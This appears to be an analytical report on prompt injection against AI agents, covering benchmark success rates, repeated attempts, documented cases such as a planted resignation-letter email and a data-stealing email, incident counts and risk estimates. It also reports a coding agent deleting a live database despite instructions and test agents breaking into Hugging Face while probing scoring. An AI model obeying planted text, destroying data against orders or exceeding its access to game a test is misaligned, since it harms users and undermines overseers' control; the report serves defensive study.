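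OpenAI's models rank differently in the two developers' tests. Sol was the most resistant version of GPT-5.6 on the Gray Swan benchmark but the least resistant in OpenAI's tests. The differences in OpenAI's figures are small, so this may not mean much, but it suggests that a ranking from one test may not hold on another. Li and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale when they ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests from users, so a low injection success rate is not good evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

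The rate for a single model can also vary widely with the software around it. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a screen. According to Anthropic figures cited by VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. These safeguards are part of Anthropic's software, so a company that builds its own browser agent on the same model may not have them.

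The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes the best result so far. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. This sample is too small to establish that the failure rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people might try, an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would get a perfect score in about one in 14 tests of this size. Real attackers also look for scenarios that a test left out. The same model did fail occasionally on the Gray Swan benchmark.

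It is unclear whether letting a model reason before it acts helps it resist planted instructions. Opus 4.8 with safeguards resisted every attack in its browser test when reasoning was off, but failed in 0.5% of attempts when it was on. Among the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. In the 2025 competition, reasoning slightly helped one Claude model and barely helped OpenAI's o3-mini.

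### What happens over many attempts

Low rates add up if the attacker can keep trying. For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the 2026 competition, 100 attempts would give

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

and at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten attempts would give

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Some developers publish rates for repeated attempts, so readers can check the formula. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes a Gray Swan test that used particularly strong attacks. As far as the reports specify, all the rates are for models without extra safeguards.

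| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula gives too high a figure every time. Rounding could explain part of the gap in the last two rows, but not the gap between 99% and 63%. The main reason is probably that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task. Attacks on 20 of them succeed 2.5% of the time, and attacks on the other 80 never succeed. The average success rate is 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.5 in the competition. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker would have succeeded on about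 92% of the 20 vulnerable tasks, which is 18% of all the tasks, while the formula gives 39%.

Participants in the competition made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If they had divided their attempts evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13. The uneven division of attempts would account for some of the difference, but several scenarios were probably close to immune to anything participants tried.

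A defence that works well against a single attempt can fail against repeated ones. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 operating a screen reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

Attempts also depend on each other because attackers learn. A participant who found a weakness could use it again, which may be why attacks on several models succeeded noticeably more often partway through the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. Once an attacker has found a text that works, its chance of working again is therefore much closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

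Differences in success rate between planted messages matter most when someone attacks many people at once. Suppose one message in 100 works half the time and the other 99 never work, so the average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who sends each of 1,000 people a randomly chosen message will succeed about five times. If he first tests the messages privately on the same assistant his victims use, then sends everyone the one that works, he could succeed about 500 times. The real number would probably be lower, because his victims' assistants would have different requests, documents and filters from his own. Each victim would still receive only one message, and nobody else would see the ones that failed in testing.

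## How severe the harm has been in deployed systems

Evidence that prompt injection has harmed real users is much scarcer than evidence from tests, and headlines often mix the two. A test can show that an agent obeys a planted instruction half the time, but harm occurs only when an attacker uses such an instruction on a real user.

### From demonstrated flaws to measured losses

A flaw counts as exploited, rather than only demonstrated, once someone uses it against real users, even if the attack fails. The strongest evidence of harm is a measured loss, which requires identifying a victim, working out what they lost and tracing the loss to planted content. The table sorts the best-documented cases.

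| Harm | Demonstrated flaw | Exploited flaw | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, the birthday sent out by ChatGPT | Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data | None |
| Misinformation | False conclusions in Gemini Deep Research | Recommendation poisoning, hidden instructions in academic papers | Perhaps one developer's $2,500 |
| Behaviour change | Friendly Fire, false notes in persistent memory, the Atlas resignation letter | The file in the Downloads folder, probably Cline | None |

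The resignation letter comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI had trained a model to look for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. One attack was an email with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI found this attack itself and retrained the agent.

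No user is known to have lost data or money through the exploited flaws.

The only sum of money in the table is the $2,500 that a developer says he lost after using faulty code from ChatGPT. It is unclear whether someone planted the code to deceive people. If no one did, the loss did not result from an attack.

### What a severity score measures

News reports about flaws like EchoLeak often quote a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. Databases usually publish the base score, which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage a successful attack could do. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over the internet, without an account and without any action by the victim. It also scores higher if the attacker could read confidential data, change data or disable the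 system.

Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets a stranger read all of a system's confidential data over the internet but not change anything typically scores 7.5 if the attack requires no action by the victim and 6.5 if it does. This distinction is hard to apply to agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of agent failures, notes that EchoLeak did not require a click but worked only while the user was asking Copilot a question. Counting such a question as an action by the victim can lower a score by a full point, but it does not change how many people an attacker has hurt.

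The CVSS base score does not count victims. A flaw that researchers reported before anyone exploited it can get the same score as one that criminals used against thousands of people. CVSS has an optional measure of whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, but published scores often omit it. A high score is therefore a good reason to fix a flaw quickly, but it is not evidence that the flaw has harmed anyone.

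The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) suits data leaks better than misinformation. A false answer can mislead a user without changing any data in the system, so a score based on damage to the system may miss most of the harm.

### Counts of real incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. Researchers demonstrated 89 of them on products on sale or in use, and 76 of these (85%) were prompt injection. Another 72 incidents caused harm outside a test, and only two of these (3%) were prompt injection. The remaining 38 came from developers' evaluations and threat reports about attack campaigns.

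Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker. For example, *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a coding agent on Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, after repeated instructions not to change anything. Incidents without an attacker also account for most of the recent growth, rising from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

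Injection's share of the harm could be higher than 3%, since companies may not notice a leak or may keep quiet about it, whereas researchers publish their successful attacks. The catalogue also contains little evidence about misinformation. Among the 76 demonstrated injections, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without permission, which leaves few cases in which the only harm was a false answer. This is probably because people rarely report a false answer as a security event.

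Official reports may not fill these gaps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Providers don't have to report that an attacker gained control of a system unless this caused harm, so a flaw like EchoLeak could go unreported if it harmed no one. The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

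The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how hidden instructions in websites or databases can hijack an agent. It considers these attacks particularly hard to defend against because neither the user nor the developer controls the outside content. This judgement about the difficulty of defence does not imply that many people have already lost data or money.

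### Why break-ins by agents under test do not count

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) cites reports of similar incidents during tests of models from Anthropic and Meta. This section leaves out these break-ins, although they affected real companies.

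No outsider planted anything to cause the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe them as cases in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained access to outside systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Their goal came from the test, not from text someone had written for them to find, as it would in a prompt injection.

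Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's agents, so this was a safety failure. A filter for planted instructions would not have helped, because there were none to find. Strict limits on network access could help prevent both kinds of failure.

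The break-ins are still relevant to how much harm an injection could do. If an agent can break into a company while pursuing a test score, an attacker might be able to use a planted instruction to make it break into a target they choose. But these agents were in hacking tests, and an ordinary office assistant should have far fewer tools for breaking into systems.

### A rough estimate for random web pages

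Since so few real cases are known, it helps to estimate how many there should be. Suppose a million agents each read 1,000 random web pages a day, a billion pages in total. The search of Common Crawl in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found planted instructions on about 8 pages per million, and closed-source models obeyed such instructions in 0.6% of trials. About 0.08% of the instructions sought data. The daily numbers are then

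1 billion × 8 per million ≈ 8,000 injections met

8,000 × 0.6% ≈ 48 followed

48 × 0.08% ≈ 0.04 followed that seek data

At this rate, the million agents would together follow an instruction to reveal data about 15 times a year. Most of those instructions seek only the system prompt. The agents would follow instructions that ask for secrets such as access keys about five times a year. By the same method, they would follow roughly five instructions a day to promote or favour something, and one every two days to run a harmful command. A single agent would follow a planted instruction of any kind about once in 57 years.

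These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using the rate of about 3% found for most kinds of model on plain text would raise the 48 to about 240, although agents that read plain text also receive fewer of the injections. The estimate also assumes that models follow every kind of instruction equally often, but they may be less likely to reveal a password than to print random numbers.

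The 48 is a count of instructions followed. The number of people harmed would probably be smaller, because an agent that follows a command to delete files does no damage if it doesn't have permission to delete them.

### Why a chosen victim is different

Every number in this estimate changes when an attacker emails a particular person. The message is already in the inbox, so the victim's agent does not have to come across one of 8 pages in a million. The attacker can also write the text for one product and test it beforehand, so the 0.6% figure for crude prompts copied from websites does not apply. If the attacker wants data, all of the instructions seek it, compared with 0.08% in this estimate.

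OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a real example of a prompt injection email, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up on a company restructuring but was designed to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for detailed research on that day's emails about new employees.

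Suppose an attacker sends a message like this to 1,000 people and one in ten makes a suitable request. He would succeed about

1,000 × 10% × 50% = 50 times

Under the estimate for random pages, agents would have to read about 25 billion pages to follow even one instruction that seeks data.

The 50% success rate is for one attack and one well-matched request, and many attacks succeed less often. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to steal data through ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, a separate check looks for conversation data that is about to be sent to an outsider, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Mail filters would also stop some messages. But even if only 1% of attacks on suitable requests succeeded, the attacker would expect one success from 1,000 emails, which cost very little to send.

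A determined attacker can also try more than once. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that injection success rates had fallen during the year, but that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. The newest models resist attacks better than that on some tests. Even so, the average risk across a million agents is a poor guide to the risk for a finance director whose assistant reads mail from strangers.

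### Do few known losses mean low risk?

The lack of measured losses suggests a simple argument for not worrying much about prompt injection.

1. If planted content often caused serious harm, people would have noticed and reported many cases.
2. People have reported few cases.
3. Therefore planted content does not often cause serious harm now.
4. The near future will be like the present.
5. Therefore the risk is low.

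People have reported few cases, and the catalogue lists only two. Whether they would have noticed more depends on the type of harm. Missing money shows up on a bank statement and a deleted database is soon obvious, but copying a file leaves the original in place. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, users received a normal summary in 95% of the leaks. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier may never suspect anything.

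The catalogue offers some support for this. Among the incidents that caused real harm, data loss was the most common, with 32 cases against 10 for data disclosure. In contrast, more than half of the demonstrated injections disclosed data. Accidental deletions by agents must explain part of the difference, but people may also notice deletions more easily than leaks. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that planted instructions rarely cause large payments or deletions, but weaker evidence that they rarely cause leaks and very weak evidence that they rarely cause misinformation.

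Even when a company notices an attack, it may not report it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and that a compromised agent might alter the logs that would reveal the attack. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attack that builds up slowly in an agent's memory might take longer than that to discover. If people report a share *r* of harmful cases, then

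actual cases = reported cases ÷ r

Two reported cases would mean 20 actual cases if 10% are reported, and 2,000 if 0.1% are. Nobody knows the reporting rate, so under-reporting is a good reason to distrust the low count but does not support any particular higher one.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the near future will be like the present, because developers keep giving agents more permissions. According to Google, attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and a hijacked system often could not carry out a malicious action reliably. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can now use agents to automate their own work.

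David C makes a similar point using the history of SQL injection. Attackers knew about it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. Anyone who had judged the danger of SQL injection in 2000 by the losses up to then would have badly underestimated it. But this is only one precedent, and the makers of AI agents have had more warning than many early web developers had.

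There are also good reasons to expect slow growth. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software to sophisticated attacks on AI models. The older methods are cheaper and more reliable. The pranks and experiments that Google found on the web are consistent with this preference. Even the commands to delete all of a user's files were so simple that Google thought they were unlikely to work.

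However, the research on attackers' preferences predates most of today's agents and concerns attacks that take technical skill to develop, whereas a planted instruction can be a few sentences in an email. A criminal who already sends phishing messages could add hidden text for the recipient's assistant with little extra effort, so attackers' preference for phishing may not protect people for long.

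Risk depends on the size of a loss as well as its frequency. One hijacked agent with access to a hospital's records could do more harm than thousands of agents that print random numbers. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, expected attacks on AI systems to often cause substantial incidents if current practices continued, with a low but plausible chance of a catastrophe. That forecast covers all attacks on AI systems, not only prompt injection.

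The argument is reasonably convincing for someone whose agent reads ordinary web pages and can do little else, but much less so for a company whose agent reads email from strangers and can open confidential files.

### Whether anyone can remove the weakness completely

How bad the harm becomes also depends on whether developers can eventually fix prompt injection, as they largely did with SQL injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that they never will, given how language models work, and he warns against products that claim to stop it. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

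OpenAI also considers a complete solution unlikely. Its post on Atlas compares prompt injection to online scams, which people keep adapting. The company is still optimistic about reducing the risk in practice, partly because of the model that found the resignation attack. That model drafts a text to plant, tests it on a simulated agent, and revises it before making a final attempt. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers lack. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that work and hopes to find most of them before criminals do.

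*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google combines model training with separate detectors and fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action. It can change the rules quickly when someone discovers a new attack, without waiting to retrain a model.

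David C, OpenAI and Google do not expect a complete fix for prompt injection. David C would keep language models out of some jobs altogether, while OpenAI and Google emphasise improving their agents while people use them. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in favouring that approach. Their admission that the problem will probably persist is more credible because it does not help their sales.

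The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. People vary, so a scam that fools one person may not fool the next, whereas planted text that works on one copy of a model may work on many others. But a developer can update every copy of its model within days, which is impossible with people.

The three agree more on practical measures than their forecasts suggest. OpenAI's 2026 post recommends assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what agents can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can issue. David C likewise prefers fixed limits outside the model to filters that try to recognise every attack. His pessimism is about current language models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps instructions and data apart.
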